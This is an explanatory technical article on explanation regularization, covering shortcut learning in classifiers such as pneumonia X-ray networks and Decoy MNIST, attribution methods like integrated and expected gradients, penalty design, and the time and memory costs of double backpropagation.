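# Attribution priors and explanation regularization: training models to rely on intended features

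## Explanations as a training signal

Explanation regularization trains machine learning models to base their predictions on the features their designers intend. It is also called attribution priors, explanation-guided learning or machine learning from explanations. An attribution method scores how much each input feature (a pixel, a word, the activity of a gene) contributed to a prediction, and a penalty on those scores is added to the usual training loss for wrong answers. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the first such penalty. The penalty is meant to change what the model computes, but it may mainly change the scores, and much of the research since 2017 bears on which of the two happens.

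### Why held-out data can miss a shortcut

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays pooled from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

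Pneumonia labels were far more common at one training hospital, Mount Sinai (34.2 percent of X-rays), than at the other, NIH (1.2 percent). A rule that ranks patients by hospital alone gets an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. Within a single hospital, where that rule is useless, the trained network had AUCs of only 0.805 and 0.733.

Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right on more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted, among other things, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Nobody showed that the pneumonia network used the token, although retellings of the case often confuse the two networks. A controlled experiment provides better evidence that the pneumonia network used the hospital in some form. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000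 patients with the same overall pneumonia rate and varied only the split of cases between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the held-out images but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images.

A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model, is a shortcut. Testing on held-out data from the same source cannot reveal it, because the token (or whatever else marks the hospital) predicts pneumonia there just as well as in training. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons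 were in the other two corners. Shape, position, or the number of white pixels was therefore enough to classify every picture in the training set and in any test set made the same way. The network had learned to use position, which the experimenters discovered only when they moved the shapes around.

Testing on data from another hospital can reveal some shortcuts but miss others. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that COVID-19 classifiers lost half of their performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Some of the remaining performance may also have come from shortcuts, because cues such as the patient's position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets.

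### Attribution methods

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers giving each feature's contribution to the output f(x), relative to a baseline x′. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image.

Suppose an X-ray had only two features, the cloudiness of the lung x₁ and the brightness of a hospital tag x₂, and a model computed the pneumonia score

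f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2 · min(x₂, 1).

The score rises with the tag's brightness until the brightness reaches 1, and further brightness doesn't change it. The X-ray x = (1, 2), for example, has a score of 3.

The **input gradient** is the derivative of the output with respect to each feature at that one input:

gᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

Here it is (1, 0). The tag gets 0 because, at brightness 2, making it slightly brighter or darker doesn't change the score. Yet blacking out the tag would lower the score from 3 to 1. This problem is called saturation, and Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate it on a one-variable network that levels off in the same way.

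**Integrated gradients**, their remedy, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With the baseline (0, 0), the derivative for the lung is 1 all the way, so the lung gets 1 × 1 = 1. For the tag it is 2 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, which averages to 1, and the tag gets 2 × 1 = 2. The two attributions add up to 3, exactly the difference between the score of the X-ray and the score of the baseline. This property is **completeness**:

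Σᵢ IGᵢ(x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′).

The input gradient lacks it; in the example its entries add up to 1.

The choice of baseline matters. Against a black image, a black pixel always gets zero, since xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, therefore average over many baselines drawn from the training data D, which gives **expected gradients**:

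EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ], with x′ drawn from D and α uniformly from 0 to 1.

Because the formula is an average, random draws can estimate it with little computation during training. Suppose D holds two X-rays, the blank (0, 0) and a clear lung with the same bright tag, (0, 2). The first gives the attributions (1, 2), as before. The second gives (1, 0), since its tag matches the input's. Their average is (1, 1). The tag's attribution has halved because half of the baselines already have the tag. Completeness still holds, with the average output over the baselines in place of f(x′). The baselines score 0 and 2, which average to 1, and the attributions sum to 3 − 1 = 2.

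More than one attribution can satisfy completeness. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the possible orders of switching the features on, assigns half to each feature. Both attributions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them somewhat subjective. They prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its class that treats interchangeable features alike, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Anyone who trains on attributions therefore has to choose a method, and cannot determine the choice from the data.

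### The general objective

Erion and colleagues write the training problem as

minimize over θ:  L(θ; X, y) + λ · Ω(Φ(θ, X)).

θ stands for the model's parameters, X for the training inputs and y for their labels. L is the task loss, which measures wrong answers. Φ is a table of attributions with a row for each training example and a column for each feature. Ω, the attribution prior, turns that table into a single number that is low when the attributions look as they should. (The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics: Ω plays the part of a log-probability over possible attributions.) The strength λ sets how much this explanation loss counts against the task loss.

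Penalties differ in how much somebody has to specify beforehand. Take the attributions (1, 2) that integrated gradients gave to lung and tag.

- **Push marked features to zero.** A mask m has a 1 at every irrelevant feature and a 0 elsewhere, and the penalty is Σᵢ (mᵢφᵢ)², where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. With the tag marked, it comes to 2² = 4. Ross and colleagues took this route, with input gradients as the attribution. They chose to shrink the irrelevant gradients rather than enlarge the relevant ones because nobody can say in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.
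- **Match a target value.** The penalty is Σᵢ (φᵢ − tᵢ)². With the target t = (3, 0), all credit to the lung, it is 4 + 4 = 8. This needs an opinion on how much each feature should matter, not just on which ones should.
- **Impose a pattern.** Erion and colleagues penalize differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels (|1 − 2| = 1, if lung and tag were neighbours) or of related genes, or they reward a table in which a few features hold most of the total. No one has to mark anything, but then nothing in a smoothness penalty distinguishes a tag from a lung.

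Masking also relies on the shortcut being confined to a specific part of the image. In the X-rays studied by Zech and colleagues, nearly three quarters of the image regions were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95 percent certainty. Masking the token would have left most of the information that identifies the hospital in place.

Ross and colleagues state openly that the case for training on explanations is conditional. If explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining them to fit domain knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, write that researchers increasingly doubt the assumption that explanations are faithful, since small manipulations can alter gradient-based attributions without altering predictions. The assumption already fails in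 the toy model. When the loss uses input gradients, the penalty on the tag at (1, 2) is zero before training starts, even though the tag supplies two of the three points.

A penalty that changes the attributions must also change the function the model computes, because the three methods above depend only on that function. But the penalty may change only the function's slopes near the training examples, leaving the model still reliant on the shortcut for its answers.

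### Report, reliance and representation

A penalty might change the reported attribution, the model's reliance on the feature (how much the output changes when the feature changes and the rest of the input stays fixed), or whether the model represents the feature internally. These don't always change together, so each needs its own test.

Changes in a model's attributions should be tested with a second attribution method that was not used in the loss. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) used five such methods in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, and included the input gradient, the only method in their loss, for comparison. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs, added shortcuts of three kinds (a coloured patch in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a tint over the whole image), and trained networks with penalties on input gradients. The share of attribution falling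 on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. It rose most reliably under methods that also use gradients, and less reliably under methods that alter parts of the image or fit a simpler model to the output. Accuracy with the shortcut randomized improved by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on pictures with everything but the clothing removed, which uses the same masks but no attributions, improved it by up to 4.8 points. The shortcuts are synthetic, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to hospital data, but the results show that a model's attributions can change a lot while its behaviour changes little.

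Testing whether a model relies on a feature requires changing the feature itself. DeGrave and colleagues saw in attribution maps that their COVID-19 classifiers gave weight to laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of an X-ray. They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Dembinsky and colleagues had full control of their images, so they could also show the network only the clothing or only the shortcut and compare the accuracies.

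Where nobody can edit the inputs, **worst-group accuracy** is the usual substitute. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sort the examples into groups by label and shortcut value together, and take the accuracy in the group where the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of P(prediction is correct | example is in g).

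The Waterbirds dataset places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, giving four groups. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training classified 97.3 percent of images correctly on average, but only 60.0 percent in its worst group. Worst-group accuracy is a less direct measure of reliance on the background than editing the images, because one group may be harder for unrelated reasons. Forming the groups also requires knowing what the shortcut is.

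A probe tests whether a network represents a property. It is a small classifier that predicts the property from the network's internal activations h. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), with W and b fitted to labelled examples (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences with about 80 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Much of that accuracy came from word vectors pretrained on other text. In models that started from random vectors, it was closer to 60 percent.

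A network can also learn the intended features but make little use of them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that networks that rely heavily on backgrounds have usually learned the intended features too, and that retraining only the last layer is often enough to shift their reliance to those features.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, measured both what a model relies on and what it represents. They built a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background matched in every training image, so the labels gave no reason to prefer one over the other. In the test set each bird appeared on both backgrounds, so the mismatched groups did not contain harder birds than the matched ones. They penalized attribution to a direction inside the network that encodes the background,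 rather than attribution to pixels. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6 percent without a penalty and between 93 and 97.7 percent with one, depending on the attribution method.

All of these penalties reduced the network's reliance on the background, but they did not always remove information about the background from its representation. When the penalty acted on the gradient at the last layer, a probe fitted before training could still detect the background almost perfectly. When it acted on the gradient multiplied by the activation, the land and water images of each kind of bird collapsed onto each other in the representation. Training can bring that product to zero by shrinking either factor, the output's sensitivity to the background or the trace of the background in the activations.

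## Decoy digits: penalizing input gradients

Ross and colleagues tested their penalty on datasets to which they had added a shortcut. This let them break the link between shortcut and label at test time and measure how much accuracy a network lost.

### The loss

Take a dataset with N examples, D features and K classes. The label yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives that class. Someone also supplies a mask A, with Aₙd = 1 where feature d should be irrelevant to example n. The loss is

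L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σd (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is low when the correct class gets a high probability. The middle term is the explanation loss, which here penalizes the squared gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to the masked features. The last term is weight decay, which keeps the parameters θ small.

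The summed log probability measures how far a prediction is from an even guess, or from "total uncertainty", as Ross and colleagues describe it in their conference slides. With two classes, it is −1.39 for a 50/50 prediction, −2.41 for 90/10 and −4.62 for 99/1. The penalty therefore discourages the network from becoming more or less confident when a masked feature changes, although it can miss a change from 90/10 to 10/90 because both have the same sum. Ross and colleagues chose this sum mostly for empirical reasons. Log probabilities worked better than probabilities, whose gradients are large mainly near the decision boundary (where the predicted class changes), and summing over the classes was slightly more stable than using only the predicted class.

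Ross and colleagues penalized large irrelevant gradients rather than small relevant ones partly because they didn't know how large a relevant gradient should be. Another reason was that even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient far from the decision boundary. If a network assigns 99.9 percent probability to an image being a 7, changing one pixel of the 7 should hardly affect the prediction. A penalty that required a large gradient there could reduce the network's confidence in a correct answer. However, a network trained only to shrink irrelevant gradients can still use any feature outside the mask, including a second shortcut.

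Each example has its own mask, so the shortcut can be in a different place in each one, and an example without a mask adds nothing to the middle term. Masking every feature of every example gives a general smoothness penalty, which Drucker and Le Cun used in 1992 to improve generalization. Training on the middle term requires second derivatives, so each step takes more computation. Deleting the masked features would take less, but Ross and colleagues preferred a soft penalty because masks made by people may be imprecise.

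### Decoy MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. Ross and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units, and it classified 96 percent of the test images correctly.

They then added a decoy, a grey swatch of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training set, the shade of the swatch was 255 − 25y, where y is the digit and shades run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A 3 therefore always had a light swatch (180) and a 7 a dark one (80). In the test set, the shades were random. With the swatches added, a network's training accuracy rose from 98 to 99.6 percent, but its test accuracy fell to 55 percent. It misclassified one of the test 7s as a 3 because of the swatch.

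Penalizing input gradients on the swatches in every training image restored test accuracy to the level of the network trained without decoys.

This is good evidence that the network's behaviour changed. A random swatch carries no information about the digit, so the 41 points of accuracy that the first network lost measure its reliance on the swatch without depending on any attribution method. In his master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), Ross concludes that the penalty "actually changes why our model makes predictions", and for this dataset he is right. But the network had only about 41,000 parameters, and the shortcut was in 16 pixels whose location was known exactly. Painting the swatches black would also have removed the shortcut, so the experiment shows that the penalty can work but not that it is needed for a shortcut like this.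 There are also harder versions of the task, such as the one in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), where the decoy and digit randomly swap places.

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, repeated the experiment and added a version with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They measured accuracy and how strongly three attribution methods highlighted the decoy. One was the input gradient, which the loss also used. The others were GradCAM, which scores image regions from the activations of a late layer, and LIME, which hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output.

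| | Test accuracy (%) | Decoy score, input gradient | Decoy score, GradCAM | Decoy score, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST, no penalty | 78.9 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Decoy MNIST, penalty | 98.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Decoy Fashion-MNIST, no penalty | 58.3 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| Decoy Fashion-MNIST, penalty | 89.4 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 |

Networks trained without decoys reached 98.8 and 89.1 percent, so the penalty recovered all of the lost accuracy on both datasets. The input gradient shows no remaining influence from the decoy, but GradCAM and LIME still give it between about a third and two thirds of its former score. Some of that remaining score may reflect real sensitivity too weak to change the answers, and some may be blur, since both methods score regions rather than single pixels.

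As a control, Friedrich and colleagues also gave the penalty arbitrary masks. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points on Decoy MNIST and 1.4 on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, compared with 19.9 and 31.1 for correct masks. Most of the benefit therefore comes from marking where the decoy is, and little from the general smoothing that any gradient penalty brings. A few dozen correct masks were enough to get this benefit.

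Their comparison also supports shrinking irrelevant gradients. HINT, one of the methods they tested, rewards GradCAM attribution to the relevant region. On Decoy Fashion-MNIST it reached 58.2 percent accuracy, no better than ordinary training, while penalizing GradCAM attribution to the decoy gave 78.6 percent. Apparently, a network can give the clothing more attribution and still use the decoy.

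The role of weight decay is less clear. Ghitu and colleagues tested the gradient penalty on Decoy MNIST with a single hidden layer of 512 units. Average accuracy over the groups rose from 63.9 to 92.2 percent, and worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4 to 85.4 percent. But only the penalized network had weight decay, so the comparison mixes two changes. The penalized network's accuracy hardly changed when they used fewer masks with the same weight decay, but it fell quickly when they reduced both. Weight decay probably contributed to the improvement in their experiment. It can't explain the original result, because Ross and colleagues used the same weight decay (λ₂ = 0.0001) with and without the penalty.

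### Two rules that both work

Ross and colleagues also built a dataset with two equally good rules, unlike Decoy MNIST, where one rule is right and the other wrong. They wanted to test whether the penalty could determine which rule a network learns. The images are 5 by 5 pixels in four possible colours. In class 1, the four corners all have the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. Neither is true in class 2, so a network can classify perfectly from either the corners or the top row.

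Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule on every random restart. With the corners masked, it switched to the top row. The switch took about 1,000 masked examples, or 5 percent of the dataset, when the masks were scattered at random through training. When every minibatch (the group of 256 examples used for one update) included some masked examples, 50 were enough, or about 0.2 percent of the dataset. The switch was gradual, and the network used a mixture of the two rules over a wide range of λ₁ and of the number of masks.

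The evidence for this switch is weaker than the evidence from the digits. Ross and colleagues identified the rule in use by checking where the largest input gradients fell, but the penalty acts directly on those gradients. Accuracy couldn't show which rule the model used, since both rules give the same answer on these images. Images that satisfied only one of the rules would have tested the switch directly.

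In a second experiment on the same images, masking did change the network's behaviour. With everything except the corners masked, the network reached 95 percent accuracy with fewer than 100 training examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Masking the corners instead lowered accuracy when data was scarce, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn. The four corners can match in 4 ways, while the three top-row pixels can all differ in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways.

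The third dataset, Iris-Cancer, is a table with 100 rows. Each row combines 30 measurements of a breast tumour with 4 measurements of an iris flower, and each diagnosis is always paired with the same iris species. The network's average test accuracy was 92 percent, but it fell to 81 percent when Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test set. When they penalized the input gradients for those measurements during training, test accuracy was almost the same with and without them. This is again a test of reliance, but a small one. Each test set had about 33 rows, although the results are averaged over 350 random splits. Anyone who knew about the problem could also have deleted the four flower columns before training.

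Finding the problem may be harder than fixing it. When Ross and colleagues applied LIME to the unpenalized Iris-Cancer network, it identified only one important feature, which came from the tumour data. Someone who inspected the network only with LIME would have had no reason to mask the Iris features.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The usual way to choose λ₁ is to try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, which is data held back from training. If the validation set contains the same shortcut, this procedure favours a weak penalty or none.

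Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the explanation loss are about equal. An untrained network that guesses evenly among ten digits has a cross-entropy of log 10, or about 2.3, per image. If the squared masked gradients came to 0.0023 per image, λ₁ should be around 1,000, which is the value they used in most of their experiments. The idea is that a much smaller penalty would leave the network relying on the shortcut, while a much larger one would outweigh the cross-entropy and keep the network from learning the labels. At very high values of λ₁, their network did no better than random guessing.

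The evidence for this rule is a curve of test accuracy against λ₁. Accuracy was highest when the two terms started out at similar sizes, and missing that point by a factor of ten made little difference. But drawing the curve required test data without the shortcut. No derivation supports the rule, and a shortcut that is harder to unlearn than a grey swatch might need a different balance.

Dembinsky and colleagues checked the rule against their own networks. One of their penalties, on attribution outside the clothing, ranged from the same size as the classification loss to a hundredth of it. Even the weaker settings changed the attributions, and stronger ones added little. For their main results, they chose the λ with the highest accuracy on images with randomized shortcuts, which is possible only when such images are available. A poor choice of λ is therefore unlikely to explain the small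 accuracy gains they found for attribution penalties, at least within the range they tried.

### Find another explanation

All of this assumes that someone knows what to mask. For cases where nobody does, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure they call find-another-explanation, which produces several models for an expert to choose from:

1. Train a network without any masks.
2. Compute its input gradients on the whole training set, and mask every feature whose gradient is at least 67 percent as large as the largest one. This usually marked 2 to 5 percent of the entries.
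3. Train a new network with these masks, so that it has to find other features.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the masks and repeat, until accuracy drops or the gradients stop moving.

On the toy colours, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third did no better than guessing, as expected with only two rules to find. On Iris-Cancer, the later networks had smaller gradients on the flower measurements and were more accurate when those measurements were removed. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition recovered the accuracy of a network trained without decoys, even though the procedure was given no information about the swatches.

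The procedure was less dependable after that. By the last repetition on Decoy MNIST, some networks had begun to use the swatches again. The researchers also tried it on posts from two internet discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. The most influential words changed from one network to the next, but test accuracy was unstable. Even when the procedure works, it only supplies candidate networks, and a person still has to recognize which one is right for good reasons.

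The 2017 paper states that the procedure has covered the space of possible models once accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. In his thesis a year later, Ross softened this to "may have" and gave a counterexample. Suppose the data has two features, both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either feature alone can classify every point, so there are two simple models to find. But a network trained normally learns a diagonal boundary that uses both features, so both have large gradients everywhere. After the first round, the mask covers both features at every point, and the second network gets a uniform penalty that doesn't steer it towards either one.

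His remedy was to train the models at the same time and penalize them for having similar gradients. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018) develop the method in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*. For each pair of models f and g, they add to the loss the squared cosine of the angle between the input gradients,

cos²(∇f, ∇g) = (∇f · ∇g)² / (‖∇f‖² ‖∇g‖²),

which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the counterexample, two diagonal models with gradients (1, 1) would pay the full penalty of 1. A straight boundary classifies all such points correctly only if neither entry of its gradient is negative, and the only two such directions at right angles are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The penalty therefore leads to one model for each feature, which is what the researchers found. It also worked on a dataset with eight features and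 four valid rules, where ordinary networks, logistic regression and decision trees all learned mixtures of the rules. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019) later reported that the cosine also tracks other measures of how much the models in a group differ.

The new version has its own weaknesses. Researchers must choose the number of models in advance, and on images, models can satisfy the penalty while still relying on the same features. For example, some pixels in MNIST are the same in every image. If two networks have very large gradients on different unchanging pixels, their gradients are nearly at right angles, but those pixels never affect an answer, so both networks can still use the same strokes of the digit. Two networks can also split the image between them, each using every other pixel. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez suggest first compressing each image into a few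 numbers that describe how the images vary, then taking gradients with respect to those numbers. On pictures of simple shapes, where horizontal position, vertical position and size all predicted the label, this almost perfectly produced one model that used horizontal position and another that used vertical position. Size was harder to isolate because the compressed description mixed it with position.

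## Differentiating through an attribution, and what it costs

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights using the derivative of the loss with respect to those weights. An explanation loss based on input gradients already contains a derivative, so each update needs a derivative of a derivative. The technique for computing it is called double backpropagation. Drucker and Le Cun used it for their 1992 smoothness penalty, which acts on the gradient of the loss ℓ itself with respect to the input:

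ℓ + λ‖∇ₓℓ‖².

A network with a low penalty value makes similar errors on similar inputs. In their experiments, the method also produced smaller weights, which kept the network's units in the nearly linear part of their range. Ross and colleagues penalized only the masked features and computed the penalty from the summed log probabilities instead of the loss.

### One training step

Take an example x with mask m, an output f, input gradients gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ and the penalty R = Σᵢ mᵢgᵢ². One training step goes as follows:

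1. A forward pass computes f and stores the activations of every layer.
2. A backward pass runs from f to the input and computes g. The software records the operations of this pass, as if they were further layers of the network.
3. The software squares the masked entries of g, adds them up, and adds λR to the task loss.
4. A second backward pass runs from this total to the weights, through the recorded operations of the first backward pass and then through the forward pass.

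The derivative of the penalty with respect to a weight θⱼ is

∂R/∂θⱼ = 2 Σᵢ mᵢgᵢ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂θⱼ.

The second derivatives here are mixed, taken once with respect to a pixel and once with respect to a weight. For the original Decoy MNIST network, with 784 input pixels and about 41,000 parameters, a full table of mixed derivatives would have 32 million entries for each image. The software never builds that table, because the formula needs only a weighted sum over the pixels. It treats the weights in that sum, vᵢ = mᵢgᵢ, as constants and differentiates a single number:

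∂R/∂θⱼ = 2 · ∂/∂θⱼ (Σᵢ vᵢgᵢ), with v held fixed.

One backward pass from a single number gives its derivatives with respect to all the parameters at once.

Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes the procedure as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth. He counts how many times a training step passes values through a layer's weights, forwards or backwards. These operations take most of the time in typical networks. With L layers, ordinary training needs 2L − 1 of them per step, and training with Drucker and Le Cun's penalty needs 4L − 1. Penalizing the gradient of anything other than the loss, as Ross and colleagues did, needs 5L − 2, because the penalty can't share its first backward pass with ordinary training. For 50 layers the counts are 99, 199 and 248, so a step with either kind of penalty should take roughly two to two and a half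 times as long as an ordinary step.

Penalizing the gradient of each class's output separately would be much slower. With ten classes and 50 layers, the count rises to 1,589, or 1,099 with a shortcut that Etmann derives for ReLU networks. Summing over the classes first, as Ross and colleagues did, keeps the count at 248.

### A worked example

Suppose a network consists of one unit with one input, the brightness x of a hospital tag, and computes f = tanh(wx + b). The tanh function is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1. With w = 2, b = −1 and x = 1, the output is tanh(1) = 0.76. The input gradient is

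g = w(1 − f²) = 0.84,

and the penalty is R = g² = 0.71. Its derivatives are

∂R/∂w = 2g(1 − f²)(1 − 2wxf) = −1.44,
∂R/∂b = −4fg² = −2.15.

Gradient descent moves each parameter against its derivative, so the penalty raises both w and b. A step of size 0.1 gives w = 2.14 and b = −0.79, and the input gradient falls from 0.84 to 0.50. But blacking out the tag (changing x from 1 to 0) changes the output by 1.53, slightly more than the 1.52 before the step. The step reduced the gradient by moving the example onto a flatter part of the curve, without reducing the unit's reliance on the tag. In real training, the task loss, weight decay and other examples also act on the weights. Drucker and Le Cun's penalty made the weights smaller, so saturation isn't inevitable, but a penalty on the slope at one point doesn't prevent it.

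Now replace tanh with a ReLU, f = max(0, wx + b), which is zero up to a kink at x = −b/w and then rises in a straight line with slope w. With the same numbers, the kink is at 0.5, the output is 1, the input gradient is 2 and the penalty is w² = 4. The derivatives are

∂R/∂w = 2w = 4,
∂R/∂b = 0.

The same step lowers w to 1.6, and the effect of blacking out the tag falls from 1 to 0.6. So the penalty still trains the weight, and here it reduces reliance on the tag. But the penalty has no gradient with respect to b. Lowering b to −2 would move the kink to x = 1 and switch the unit off, which would cut the penalty from 4 to 0. Gradient descent can't find this improvement, because the penalty stays at 4 until the kink reaches the example and then drops all at once. The kink does move from 0.5 to 0.625 during the step, but only because w changed.

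Etmann proves the general result that, in a ReLU network of any depth, a penalty on the gradient of a linear output trains the weights but has zero derivative with respect to every bias. A penalty on the gradient of log probabilities also trains the biases, because the softmax function that produces the probabilities is curved. The sudden drops could make training unstable, but Etmann finds, on a small network fitted to a sine curve, that averaging over a batch smooths them out.

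The same property matters when the penalty applies to a layer inside the network. Fel and colleagues point out that if the layers above are ReLU layers, a penalty on the gradient at that layer does not train the layers below. Multiplying the gradient by the activation makes the penalty depend directly on the output of those lower layers, so it can train them. This is how the penalty could erase the background in their Waterbirds experiment.

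Researchers sometimes replace ReLU with a smooth activation such as softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which rounds off the corner. In the example, ∂R/∂b becomes 1.15, so gradient descent lowers b and moves the bend towards the example. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that the integrated gradients of a ReLU network match those of softplus approximations to it, so the substitution need not distort that attribution. However, the sharper the softplus, the closer an example must be to the bend to produce a useful signal.

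### Time and memory

Double backpropagation also takes more memory, because the software has to keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) state in *Interpretations are Useful* that even the simplest gradient penalty more than doubles the memory needed. However, they measured a smaller increase, from 0.027 to 0.046 gigabytes, for a four-layer convolutional network on Decoy MNIST. The penalty lengthened an epoch (one pass through the training data) from 4.7 to 11.2 seconds, a factor of 2.4, which is close to the 2.6 that Etmann's count gives for four layers.

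Integrated gradients take far more compute, because each attribution averages gradients at many points between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 points. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained a convolutional network to detect toxic comments. Training took 1 minute without a penalty, 6 minutes with 10 integration points and 30 minutes with 50, so each point added roughly half a minute. The penalized network also needed more epochs to reach its best performance.

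| Penalty on | Time, relative to no penalty | Memory, relative to no penalty | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 2.4 | 1.7 | Rieger and colleagues |
| Expected gradients | 3.8 | 1.7 | Rieger and colleagues |
| Contextual decomposition | 3.6 | 2.5 | Rieger and colleagues |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 6 | – | Liu and Avci |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 30 | – | Liu and Avci |

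Expected gradients can require much less computation. With one random draw (one baseline and one point on the line to it), each training step needs only one extra gradient call. Erion and colleagues found that a trained model's attributions stabilize after 100 to 200 draws, but they argue that one draw per example is enough during training because the errors average out over the tens of thousands of draws in an epoch. They used one draw for images, 10 for gene expression and 100 for a small set of patient records.

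The averaging argument is exact only if the penalty is a linear function of the attributions, and most penalties aren't. For the toy X-ray (1, 2), with f = x₁ + 2 · min(x₂, 1) and the baselines (0, 0) and (0, 2) equally likely, a single draw gives the tag an attribution of 4 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. These draws have the correct average of 1, but their squares average 4. A squared penalty is therefore, on average, four times the square of the exact attribution, however long training lasts. The excess is the variance of one draw divided by the number of draws, so 32 draws would bring the average penalty down to about 1.1. The excess makes this a different penalty from the one on the exact attribution, but it may be useful, since the single-draw penalty reaches zero only if the tag's gradient is zero almost everywhere along the lines where its brightness changes.

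### A dispute over speed

Rieger and colleagues proposed a penalty that avoids second derivatives. It uses contextual decomposition, which splits each layer's output into the part due to a chosen group of features and the rest. The split happens during the forward pass, so training needs only one ordinary backward pass. In their test on photographs of skin lesions, they left out expected gradients because of its "prohibitively slow training and large memory requirements".

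Erion and colleagues disputed this. They downloaded the published code and timed the methods on the same skin images, training all the layers of VGG-16, a standard image network. Expected gradients ran faster and used less memory than contextual decomposition, and was nearly identical to the input-gradient penalty on both measures. They used batches of four images because contextual decomposition couldn't fit more on their graphics card, although the two gradient methods could.

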